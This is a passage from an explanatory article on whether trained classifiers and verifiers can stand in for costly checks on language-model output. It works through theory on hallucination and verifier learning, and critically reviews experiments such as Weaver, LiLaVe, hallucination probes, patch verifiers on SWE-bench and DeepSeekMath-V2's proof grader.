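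A developer could sample five thoughts and treat them as the only legal moves, so the search could return to each of them. But the thought that solves the problem may not be among the five. Treating single tokens as moves would also let the search return to the same moves, since a few tokens are usually much more likely than the rest. But an answer might then be thousands of moves deep. Jang worries that the search would also be too greedy, favoring obvious remarks that are correct but don't help solve the problem.

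A half-finished argument is also harder to evaluate than an unfinished game of Go. It may look promising and lead nowhere, or look confused just before the step that makes it work. Patel observes that Go programs can improve a move without playing the game to the end, but that nobody has an equally reliable way to improve a single step in most reasoning before solving the whole problem.

Jang thinks Patel goes too far in saying there is "no way" to do this. Google researchers tried tree structures for reasoning in 2023 or 2024, and Jang says it is still unclear whether the approach can work. He expects people to return to searching ahead, perhaps in a different form from AlphaGo's. He thinks mathematics is a better candidate than a business negotiation, because a mathematician can back up and try another path within a fairly rigid structure. He agrees with Patel that language models already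 do something like human reasoning without an explicit tree, including abandoning an approach that fails.

AlphaGo Zero's network became strong by learning from a search, but open-ended text lacks a good one. If no slow procedure reliably improves on a language model's first judgement of a text, a developer has no better judgements to train a single-pass classifier on.

### Facts that are not on the page

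A Go player can see everything that affects the result, provided they have a record of earlier positions to apply the rule against repetition. Some questions about text are similar. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer. More computation was enough to correct the mistake because the word contained all the necessary information.

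The same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Thinking for longer can't reveal a date that is neither in the question nor in the model's weights, so someone has to look it up. A classifier can replace this check only for facts it learned during training, and even those can go out of date. For example, the statement that someone holds a particular office may be true today and false next week.

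Kalai and colleagues connect errors like these to a yes-or-no question, whether a statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Take a test in which half the examples are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random from E. A language model can serve as the classifier if the developer accepts a statement whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. They proved that

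err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of test examples that it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The term δ is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

Suppose the training text consists of the birthdays of 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often, and a model has learned 800 of them. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors, so the threshold is one in 364,000. Every statement about an unlearned birthday has a probability of one in 365,000, just too low to pass. The classifier accepts the 800 true statements the model has learned and rejects everything else. In the test, it wrongly rejects a fifth of the valid half, so err_iiv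 is 10%. The share above the threshold is 80% for both the model's output and the training text, so δ is zero. The inequality then requires an error rate of at least

2 × 10% − 1/364 − 0 = 19.7%

The true rate is 19.9%, because a fifth of the model's statements are guesses and 364 out of 365 guesses are wrong.

If the model instead answered "I don't know" for those 200 people, it would make no errors. But all its output would then lie above the threshold, compared with 80% of the training text, so δ would rise to 20% and the inequality would no longer imply any errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that such errors are inevitable only for base models, which have learned only to match their training text. The usual training objective keeps their δ small. Later training can reduce these errors by teaching a model to abstain.

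For facts with no pattern, Kalai and colleagues use the share that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how many are missing from it, much as a birdwatcher who keeps spotting new species has probably missed many more. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), contrasts such one-off details with recurring regularities such as grammar, where these errors are avoidable.

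The birthday example still leaves a use for classifiers, because all the classifier's mistakes are false rejects. It can't confirm the 200 unfamiliar birthdays, but it flags every guess about them, so a developer could have someone look up the answers. But with a real model, a misconception that appears often in the training text may get a high probability and pass. The test also uses randomly chosen errors, while a developer most needs to catch errors that were probable enough for a model to generate.

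### Learning from true statements alone

A developer may have a large collection of reliable text but few labelled errors. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a detector could work from true statements alone. Their setup has a list of possible worlds, each of which makes certain statements true. The detector receives true statements from the actual world one at a time. It can check whether any given statement is true in any particular listed world, and whether the language model would make that statement. It must decide whether everything the language model would say is true. It can change its verdict, but must eventually settle permanently on the right one.

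Suppose the statements are about how many kilograms an imaginary rope can hold. In one possible world it holds any weight, and in each of the others it has a limit, such as 50 kilograms. A language model generates the claim that the rope holds every weight, and the detector receives only true statements about weights the rope can hold.

An opponent who chooses the order of the statements can defeat any detector. The opponent repeats "it holds 1 kilogram" until the detector flags the model for false claims, then repeats "it holds 2 kilograms" until the next flag, and so on. If the flags never stop, the opponent eventually presents every weight, so the rope has no limit and the detector has flagged a truthful model infinitely often. If the flags stop at some weight, the opponent repeats that weight forever, so it is the rope's limit and the detector has stopped flagging a model that makes false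 claims.

Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection is possible for a list of worlds exactly when a learner who sees only true statements can eventually work out which world is actual. Mark Gold introduced this learning problem, called identification in the limit, in 1967, and Dana Angluin later showed that it can be solved only for quite special lists.

The paper's illustration seems to be mistaken. The true statements in world i are the multiples of i, and the paper claims that no detector exists for this list of worlds. But i is its own smallest multiple, so the smallest number shown so far will eventually be i, and a detector can use it to check the model. The error doesn't affect the theorem, which the rope example illustrates correctly.

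With labelled errors, the barrier disappears for every list of worlds in the theoretical model. If the detector learns that "it holds 51 kilograms" is false, it only has to check whether the language model makes that claim. The proof waits for a label on one of the language model's false statements, which always arrives because the labels eventually cover every statement. This is a weak guarantee for someone who wants to replace checking, because a classifier is useful only if it can judge statements that nobody has labelled. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a reliable detector would need.

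The model also assumes that every statement is clearly true or false, that the examples contain no mistakes, that there are no prompts, and that the detector has unlimited computing power and time. Karbasi and colleagues argue that if detection fails even under these conditions, it should be harder in practice. That is reasonable for most of the simplifications, but the impossibility result also depends on requiring the detector to succeed in every world on the list and for every order of examples. Ordinary facts may be much easier to handle than the rope example. Developers can also usually obtain some labelled errors. In Go these come automatically, since every game with a winner also has a loser.

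In this kind of model, writing true statements can be easier than judging someone else's, because a writer can avoid doubtful statements and a checker can't. The reverse is true of sudoku. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes the key result, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024. If every world on the list has infinitely many true statements, an algorithm that sees only true examples can eventually produce new ones without further mistakes. In the world of multiples, a writer who has seen 12 and 18 can safely add 24, which is a multiple of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the only worlds still possible. A checker judging 10 needs to know more about which of those worlds is the real one, because 10 is a multiple of 1 and 2 but not of 3 or 6.

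Panigrahi and colleagues relax the requirement that mistakes must eventually stop. For any positive error rate, they construct a collection of worlds, too large to put in a list, for which an algorithm can achieve that rate but no lower. A detector under the same relaxation would have to decide whether the share of false statements exceeds some tolerance, which is closer to what developers usually want to know. Karbasi and colleagues mention this as a problem for future work.

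### Verifying reasoning that keeps changing

Self-play trains a Go network on positions like those it will later evaluate, although the attacks on KataGo showed that an opponent can still find unfamiliar ones. The text a classifier evaluates changes more, because users ask new kinds of questions and developers replace the models that answer them. The classifier's own verdicts can also change the text. If it marks the fourth step of an argument as wrong, the model will rewrite that step and resubmit the argument, and the classifier then has to evaluate an argument written in response to its earlier verdict.

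In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) worked out when training can produce a reliable verifier of step-by-step reasoning. Their verifier takes a problem and the steps so far, and classifies the latest step as legitimate or not. It accepts the argument if every step passes, and otherwise returns the first faulty step.

The easiest case is a verifier that only has to be right about arguments like those in its training data. The developer collects random arguments, each with a label for its first faulty step or a note that it has none, and picks any verifier that agrees with all the labels. Suppose a perfect verifier is somewhere in a set H of candidates. To get an error rate below ε, except for a probability q that training goes wrong, it is enough to have

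(1/ε) × (log |H| + log (1/q))

labelled arguments, using natural logarithms. With a million candidates, an error rate of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 1,700. With a billion candidates, it is about 2,400. The number rises slowly because a bad verifier has to survive every example, and each additional example makes that less likely.

This guarantee no longer holds once a model starts revising its arguments in response to the verifier. Balcan and colleagues therefore define a "trustable" verifier, which must reject every faulty argument on most problems, including arguments unlike any in the training data. The problems must still come from the same source as before. Balcan and colleagues show that the same number of training problems is enough if the set of possible steps is also finite and the developer has a complete and fairly short list of correct solutions for each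 training problem.

A developer with a list of correct solutions can generate labelled errors automatically by treating any departure from the list as a fault. If a problem has one listed solution with ten steps, and there are 50 possible steps at each point, replacing one step at a time with each of the 49 alternatives gives 490 faulty arguments. But this method would also label a sound proof as faulty if the list left it out. In ordinary language, there are too many possible next sentences for anyone to generate all the departures.

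Training may need far more data when problems have many correct solutions and the developer sees only one random solution to each. In the worst case, the number of examples must grow in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers, so a million candidates could require hundreds of thousands of examples instead of 1,700. To prove this, Balcan and colleagues divide all possible arguments into a million groups and make one group faulty. Each correct argument rules out a fault only in its own group, so after 250,000 examples, at least 750,000 groups remain untested. A verifier that accepts at least half of all correct arguments must accept many from untested groups, and has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting a faulty argument.

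The worst case is deliberately unstructured, and some structured problems need much less data. Suppose there are 20 axioms, and each candidate verifier allows a different selection of them. There are about a million candidates, but the developer can allow just the axioms that have appeared in examples of correct proofs. The number of examples needed grows with the number of axioms, not the number of selections. This verifier never accepts a faulty proof, though it may reject a correct one that uses an axiom absent from those examples.

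The formulas shouldn't be taken as forecasts for real networks. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings. Under the same assumptions, the first formula would require about a trillion labelled arguments. Networks often learn useful judgements from far fewer, so counting candidates must leave out much of what makes training work. The theory is more useful for identifying what a guarantee depends on, especially whether the training data covers the ways arguments can go wrong.

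### Code, proofs and essays

Many outputs fall between a Go position and an open-ended essay. The table compares five kinds.

| Output | What settles the verdict | Is the necessary information in the output? | Source of new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished game of Go | The rules | Yes | Self-play |
| Formal proof | A proof checker | Yes, for the formal statement | Running the checker on more attempts |
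| Computer program | Tests, for the inputs they cover | Partly, since the user's intention may be missing | Running more tests |
| Factual paragraph | Sources | Usually not | Looking up more claims |
| Essay, judged on merit | Readers, who may disagree | Partly, since readers bring their own standards | Asking more readers |

Formal proofs are text, but checking them is much more like checking games, because a developer can run the proof checker to generate as many labels as computing power allows. Differently worded steps can also leave the same statement to prove, so a search can return to a position it has already examined. DeepMind used this similarity in AlphaProof, which finds proofs in Lean by combining a language model with AlphaZero's method of learning from search. The main difference from Go is that proofs have no fixed length.

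Running a program on an input gives a definite result if the program stops. But a program may run forever, whereas the rules of a board game ensure that it ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Developers can avoid this problem by setting a time limit, as test suites usually do. A vague specification is harder to deal with. If a customer asks for "recent orders" without saying how recent, running more tests won't reveal what the customer meant.

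A network may be unable to learn the verdicts even when a task is game-like. Nim and the million rounds of hashing both offer unlimited exact labels, yet self-play failed on Nim with seven heaps, and a classifier should do no better than chance on the hashing claims. Language models learn grammar very well, although it has no official checker. Unlimited labels make it possible to train a classifier on more examples and test whether it works, but they don't create a pattern for it to learn.

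An essay's merit may have no correct verdict for a classifier to approximate. Suppose 70% of readers prefer the first of two essays, 30% prefer the second, and further discussion doesn't change their minds. A classifier that always picks the majority's choice will agree with a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time. Neither a better classifier nor more search can improve on that without knowing who the reader is. The classifier may be an excellent substitute for a survey of readers, but the developer still has to decide whose preferences should count.

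## Experiments in which classifiers replaced checks on generated text

Researchers have trained classifiers to replace several kinds of checks on generated text, including panels of judging models, web searches and test suites. Most report high accuracy. The reliability of these results depends on whether the test questions were new to the classifier and whether the check that supplied the labels was correct.

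### Weaver's panel of verifiers

A language model that answers a hard question 100 times is often right at least once, but that answer still has to be picked out from the rest. Weaver, the system whose scores Iyengar compared with voting, does this by combining many imperfect verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 33 openly available reward models and language models prompted to act as judges, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

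Weaver turns each score into a yes-or-no vote, then estimates how reliable each verifier is from how often it agrees with the others. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and three verifiers make independent mistakes, equally often on right and wrong answers. If a verifier is right with probability a, let e = 2a − 1. Verifiers 1 and 2 then agree with probability

(1 + e₁e₂)/2

Suppose verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then e₁e₂ = 0.48, e₁e₃ = 0.32 and e₂e₃ = 0.24. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.32 and dividing by 0.24 gives e₁² = 0.64, so e₁ = 0.8 and verifier 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps, which don't require an answer key, give 80% for verifier 2 and 70% for verifier 3.

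Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the method has to assume that most verifiers do better than chance. It also assumes that verifiers make mistakes independently, so those that tend to make the same mistakes will look more reliable than they are. Weaver still needs a few labels, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the answers to about 1% of the test questions to set the voting thresholds and estimate how many answers were correct.

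Llama 3.3 70B answered each question in four sets of exam and competition questions 100 times, and Weaver chose one of the 100 answers. Weaver's choice was correct for 87.7% of questions on average, compared with 68.4% for the model's first answer and 72.2% for its most common answer. Perfect selection would have reached 91.9%, because none of the 100 answers to the remaining questions was correct.

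Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes far more computation than writing the answers, so the researchers trained a network with about 400 million parameters to read a question and an answer together and predict Weaver's score in one pass. They report that the network kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance, though other passages of the paper give 98.7%. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method picked a correct answer, with the small network trained on either 5% or 80% of the data.

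| Question set | First answer | Small network, 5% | Small network, 80% | Full Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 91.4 | 93.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9 | 42.6 | 71.8 | 73.2 |
| MMLU College | 82.6 | 83.5 | 93.1 | 94.9 |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9 | 69.2 | 87.8 | 90.2 |

The 98% figure makes the network look better than it is, because picking the first answer already achieves most of Weaver's accuracy on three of the four sets. The network kept between 85% and 95% of Weaver's improvement over the first answer, which is still a good result if the test questions were new.

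It isn't clear whether the test questions were new to the network. The researchers trained it on 80% of each benchmark's data and tested it on the remaining 20%, but they don't say whether they split the data by question or by answer. A random split by answer would put about 80 answers to every test question into the training data. The network could then learn that the panel prefers option B on a particular question and choose B when the question came up again. In a separate experiment on prompts for judges, the same researchers kept all the answers to a question together to prevent such a leak.

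The results give some reason to suspect that the researchers divided the data by answer rather than by question. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 PhD-level science questions, and a network this small is unlikely to know much of the science. With 5% of the data, it did no better than picking the first answer. If the researchers divided the data by question, training on about 158 questions brought the network almost level with the full panel on questions it had never seen, which would be remarkable. A division by answer would make this result unsurprising. A division by question would also leave only about 40 GPQA questions for testing, each worth 2.5 points, too few to measure a gap of 1.4 points. Either way, the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training data, so the experiment provides no evidence about other kinds of question.

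### What Weaver's small network saves

Saad-Falcon and colleagues say that full Weaver uses 35.35 exaFLOPs for the 100 answers to each question (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations) and that the small network uses 1.01. They call this a 99.97% saving in computation, but the two figures give a saving of 97.1%.

The most likely explanation is that the 1.01 exaFLOPs include the computation for generating the answers. The paper also says that the small network adds 0.57% to that computation, which is the ratio of its 400 million parameters to the generator's 70 billion. If generation takes about 1.00 exaFLOPs, the network adds about 0.006, and the total rounds to 1.01. The panel would then account for about 34 of the 35.35 exaFLOPs. Replacing 34 with 0.006 saves about 99.98%, close to the claimed 99.97%. *Weaver*, a post about the project (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, 2025),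 applies the 99.97% only to verification. The paper elsewhere gives a saving of 97.3% for generation and verification together.

Neither figure includes the work of labelling the training data. The researchers had to run the full panel on 80% of the data to train the network, so within these benchmarks the network could have saved at most a fifth of the panel's work. Training a network to replace the panel is worthwhile only if the network then judges many new questions, and the experiment may not have tested that.

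Weaver has also supplied rewards for training. PyTorch's *Supercharging LLMs* compares it with a single reward model and an answer key as sources of reward in reinforcement learning. Weaver closed 50–65% of the gap between the single reward model and the answer key for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 35–54% for one with 32 billion. On MATH-500, the models trained with Weaver finished 5.8 and 7.1 points behind those trained with the answer key. The post describes the reward as the panel's combined score but also says the small network kept up with generation, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the result.

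### Reading correctness from hidden states

A model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, may indicate that an answer is wrong. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski et al., 2025) introduces LiLaVe, a classifier built to detect wrong answers from these states. While Llama 3.1 8B writes a solution to a mathematics problem, LiLaVe takes the hidden states from five of the model's 32 layers at each of the last 16 tokens. Decision trees convert each of these 80 hidden states into a probability that the final answer is right, and LiLaVe averages the 80 probabilities.

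A program labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with a key, so a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning counted as correct. About 5,000 labelled solutions to 1,000 problems were enough to train LiLaVe for each benchmark.

The researchers measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen correct solution higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On new problems from five benchmarks, LiLaVe's AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.93. Two verifiers with 8 billion parameters, each trained on more than 250,000 examples, scored 0.73 to 0.90 and 0.75 to 0.90. Asking Llama how confident it was gave much lower AUCs, from 0.60 to 0.79.

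LiLaVe's accuracy varied on kinds of problems it wasn't trained on. A version trained on school word problems scored 0.87 on linear equations and 0.84 on competition problems. A version trained on competition problems scored 0.53 on linear equations, barely better than guessing, even though linear equations are much easier than competition problems.

A high AUC can also overstate how useful a classifier is for choosing between answers to one problem. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of each. A classifier that detected only whether a problem was hard would have an AUC of 0.90, but it would be useless for picking the best of several solutions to one problem because it would give them all the same score. LiLaVe probably relies partly on difficulty. On competition problems, it predicted correctness well above chance from the first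 few tokens, before the model had begun to work out the answer.

This may help explain why LiLaVe was disappointing in best-of-n, which picks the solution it scores highest. With more solutions to choose from, up to 16 per problem, that solution was less likely to be right than the most common answer. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that more solutions mean more chances of a wrong one that LiLaVe scores highly. Weighting a vote by LiLaVe's scores worked better than either method.

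LiLaVe's scores also helped decide when to correct a solution or generate more. Telling Llama to correct all its solutions lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, because Llama made many correct solutions wrong. Correcting only those with low LiLaVe scores raised accuracy, though the best threshold differed between benchmarks. Generating extra solutions only after a low score also gave better results than ordinary majority voting at small budgets.

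The classifier scored 1,319 solutions in about 3.4 seconds on a laptop, roughly 350 times faster than one of the larger verifiers, which took nearly 20 minutes on a graphics processor. But Llama has to write the solutions either way, so the whole process is at most twice as fast.

### Verifying a route without being able to find one

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Finding one can take an enormous search, but a proposed route is easy to check. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used this task in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* to test whether a model must learn to produce correct answers before it can recognise them.

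They gave a small language model, Pythia-1B, descriptions of networks, each with a valid route and an invalid one, and trained it to give the valid route a higher score. An explicit reward model calculates its score from the hidden state at the end of the route. An implicit reward model uses the probability that the language model would write the route itself:

β × log (probability after training / probability before training)

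where β is a fixed constant. On new examples, the explicit model ranked the valid route higher 98.0% of the time and the implicit model 99.3%. When Razin and colleagues asked the implicit model to generate valid routes, it never succeeded, even for the networks it had trained on.

The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the model started with a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a valid route, and training made valid routes ten times as likely while leaving invalid ones almost unchanged. With β = 1, valid routes score log 10, or about 2.3, and invalid ones score about 0. Every valid route ranks above every invalid one, but the model would still write a valid route only once in a hundred billion attempts. Razin and colleagues proved more generally that an implicit reward model can verify outputs without becoming any good at generating them.

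This removes one objection to learned evaluators, but it doesn't show that they can replace a check that takes a lot of computation. A program can follow a proposed route and confirm that every link exists in far less time than a billion-parameter model takes to process it. Every network in the data also had at least one valid route, so the models were never tested on claims that no route exists, which normally take a search to verify.

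Razin and colleagues also compared the two designs after training on general preference data. Implicit models were more easily misled by wording and usually did worse on paraphrased or translated answers, although they matched or beat explicit models on new subjects. The Hamiltonian-cycle results alone would have favored the implicit design.

### Probes for invented facts

For factual claims, the expensive check is usually to look up sources. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used repeated sampling instead. Their method asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates

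−Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all name the same city, the result is 0. If five name one city and five another, it is 0.69. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states, to predict from a single answer whether the semantic entropy would be high. This removed the need to sample repeated answers, which multiplies the computation by five to ten. Their probes also worked better on unfamiliar subjects than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. However, a false claim that the model repeats every time has a semantic entropy of 0, so even a perfect probe of this kind would miss it.

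*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso et al., 2025) trained probes to detect made-up names, dates and citations in long answers. A language model with a web search tool labeled the training data. The probes predict these labels from the hidden state at each token, so they can flag an invented citation while the model is still writing. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

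The searches needed to label the data are expensive, but labelled answers from one model can train probes for others, so the searches need not be repeated for each model. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although their training data included no labelled answers of this kind. They may therefore be detecting a general signal of uncertainty in the model's output.

If so, the probes can replace a search only when the model's internal state reveals the mistake. They are likely to miss widespread misconceptions and facts that have changed since the model was trained. An AUC of 0.90 means that, given an invented detail and a genuine one, a probe ranks them in the wrong order about one time in ten. That is good enough for deciding which citations a person should look up first, but not for publishing the rest unchecked.

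### Reading a patch or running tests

*R2E-Gym* (Jain et al., 2025) compared two verifiers of proposed code changes, or patches, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. One verifier wrote new tests and ran them on each patch. The other read the patch and a record of how the agent had produced it, then estimated the chance that the patch was correct without running tests.

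The agent solved 34.4% of the problems with a single attempt. When it made many attempts and a verifier chose between them, the success rate levelled off at 42–43%, whether the verifier ran newly generated tests or only read the attempts. Using both verifiers raised it to 51%, so in this comparison reading did not make running tests redundant. The generated tests often gave good and bad patches the same result, while style affected the judgments of the verifier that only read.

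*SWE-RM* (Shum and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger verifier that reads patches without running anything. By choosing between attempts, it raised one agent's success rate on the same benchmark from 51.6% to 62.0% and a stronger agent's from 67.0% to 74.6%. Shum and colleagues found that two verifiers can be almost equally good at choosing between attempts but produce very different results as rewards in reinforcement learning. A reward has to be accurate about every attempt, not just rank the best one first, and it helps if patches with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Similarly, in Iyengar's 2026 tests on software repairs, a classifier that helped to choose between several attempts did harm when it could veto a single one.

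These verifiers spare a developer from running tests on every new patch, but they were trained on test results and their choices were evaluated using the benchmark's own tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of those tests, covering 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of these problems, the tests rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*; The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*).

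That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. The share is probably lower among the problems OpenAI didn't examine, because faulty tests are one reason models keep failing. These tests rejected correct programs, unlike those Stroebl and colleagues had found, which accepted incorrect ones. For example, a bug report might ask for an error message when a date is invalid, but the test accepts only one wording, which the report never mentions.

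A classifier trained on such a test would learn to reject correct patches. If it accepted one, the benchmark would count this as a mistake, just as a chess network that correctly recognised a fortress would be marked wrong if Stockfish disagreed. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a verifier built from such a model might recognise the official solution without being able to judge a different one. The gains in *R2E-Gym* and *SWE-RM* are too large to dismiss, but a small difference between two verifiers on this benchmark is weak evidence that one is better.

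### Written proofs and formal proofs

Most mathematicians write their proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a language model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained to grade such proofs. The grader gives 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a serious error. Human experts provided its first training labels.

Training the grader on scores alone was not enough, because it can correctly give a bad proof 0 while reporting a fault that isn't there. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real. As the proofs got harder, the company replaced the experts by grading each proof many times, checking the reported faults and using the combined result as the label. This resembles Christiano's proposal for iterated amplification and shares its weakness, since labels from earlier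 versions of the grader can carry their mistakes into later ones.

The company also used the grader to train a model that writes proofs. Using a great deal of computation, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students, and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the hardest problems, it kept 64 candidate proofs and graded each one 64 times, which is 4,096 gradings per round, for up to 16 rounds. The grader replaced human experts, but this process takes far more computation than a classifier that needs only one pass.

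Repeated grading is very effective against random oversights. If a grader misses a particular flaw half the time and its gradings are independent, the chance that all 64 gradings miss it is less than one in 10^19. But if the grader never notices that kind of flaw, all 64 gradings will pass the proof.

Lean doesn't have this problem, and it usually needs far less computation than thousands of gradings. But if a formal statement leaves out a condition, it may be true even though the intended theorem is false, and Lean would then accept a proof of it. A learned grader can at least read the theorem as the mathematician wrote it.

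In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem. Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI says that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026).

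For the formalised results, readers mainly need to check that the Lean statement matches the claim in the manuscript. For the others, they have to check every argument. A learned grader could help mathematicians decide which manuscripts to read or formalise first, but if it passed a false theorem, any later paper that relied on the theorem would inherit the error.

### Learning short programs in place of a network

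A developer can also use labelled outputs to learn a few short checking programs. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) does this with a language model that writes sets of small Python functions, each of which checks one property of an output. For a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, one function might check that the answer is in that range, and another that it matches the last line of the working.

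The system runs each set of functions on labelled outputs and collects the wrong outputs that the set accepted and the correct ones it rejected. A language model diagnoses these mistakes and proposes changes, such as replacing a weak function or adding a new one. After 20 rounds, the system returns the set that best predicts the labels, favoring sets with fewer functions. The final sets had one to six functions.

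Pezeshkpour and Hruschka score each set with F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted outputs that are correct) and recall (the share of correct outputs that are accepted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On outputs from GPT-4.1, the best sets scored 80.1 out of 100 for competition mathematics, 79.6 for programming, 96.4 for calls to software tools and 81.5 for following instructions. The search improved most sets considerably. The largest gain was for tool calls, where GPT-5.4's set rose from 30.1 to 85.1.

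Those scores come from the same outputs that guided the search, so they probably overstate how well the functions would do on new ones. The researchers also tested the finished sets on answers that a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gave to the same benchmark questions. The best instruction-following set's score barely changed, from 81.5 to 79.5, but the score of GPT-5.4's set for tool calls fell from 85.1 to 49.7. Four of the five initial sets also scored exactly 49.7, which suggests that all five sets with that score gave every output the same verdict.

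Some of the functions still helped. When GPT-4.1 could run them on its drafts, its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on instruction following and from 36.7% to 43.3% on competition mathematics. The mathematics gain is four problems out of 60, and the system had used these problems to develop the functions.

The system's rules don't let the functions run other code, so its checks on programming answers can't test whether the programs work. Many of the functions check format or consistency, and a wrong answer can pass both. The functions also depend on a language model to extract details such as the final answer or the equations, so a correct function can return the wrong result if the model copies a number incorrectly. Their main advantage over a network is that a programmer can read six short functions, see what they leave out and correct them.

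### The experiments side by side

| Classifier or checker | Check it replaced | Source of labels | Tested on | Accuracy | Computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver's small network | Panel of 33 verifiers | The panel's scores | Same benchmarks; perhaps the same questions | About 98% of Weaver's accuracy | About 99.97% less for verification, 97% less overall | No clear test on new questions |
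| LiLaVe | Verifier with 8 billion parameters | Answer key | New problems, mostly of a familiar kind | AUC 0.78–0.93 | Scoring 350 times faster; at most twice as fast overall | AUC as low as 0.53 on another kind of problem |
| Hamiltonian-cycle reward models | Following the route | Known valid and invalid routes | New examples | 98.0% and 99.3% of pairs ranked correctly | More than the exact check | No test of claims that no route exists |
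| Probes for invented facts | Web search | Language model with web search | Long answers | AUC 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B | One reading of the hidden states per token | Facts on which the model is confidently wrong or out of date |
| Verifiers that read patches | Running tests | Test results | SWE-bench Verified | Success up from 34.4% to 42–43% in *R2E-Gym*, and from 67.0% to 74.6% in *SWE-RM* | No test runs for new patches | Swayed by style; faulty tests in the benchmark |
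| DeepSeekMath-V2's grader | Expert grading | Experts, then repeated grading | Competition problems | 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, for the whole system | Up to 4,096 gradings per round | Flaws that every grading misses |
| AutoPyVerifier | Benchmark's own grading | Benchmark's own grading | Outputs used in the search, then another model's answers | Best F1 79.6–96.4 on outputs used in the search | A few short functions and a model call to extract details | Some sets fail on another model's answers |
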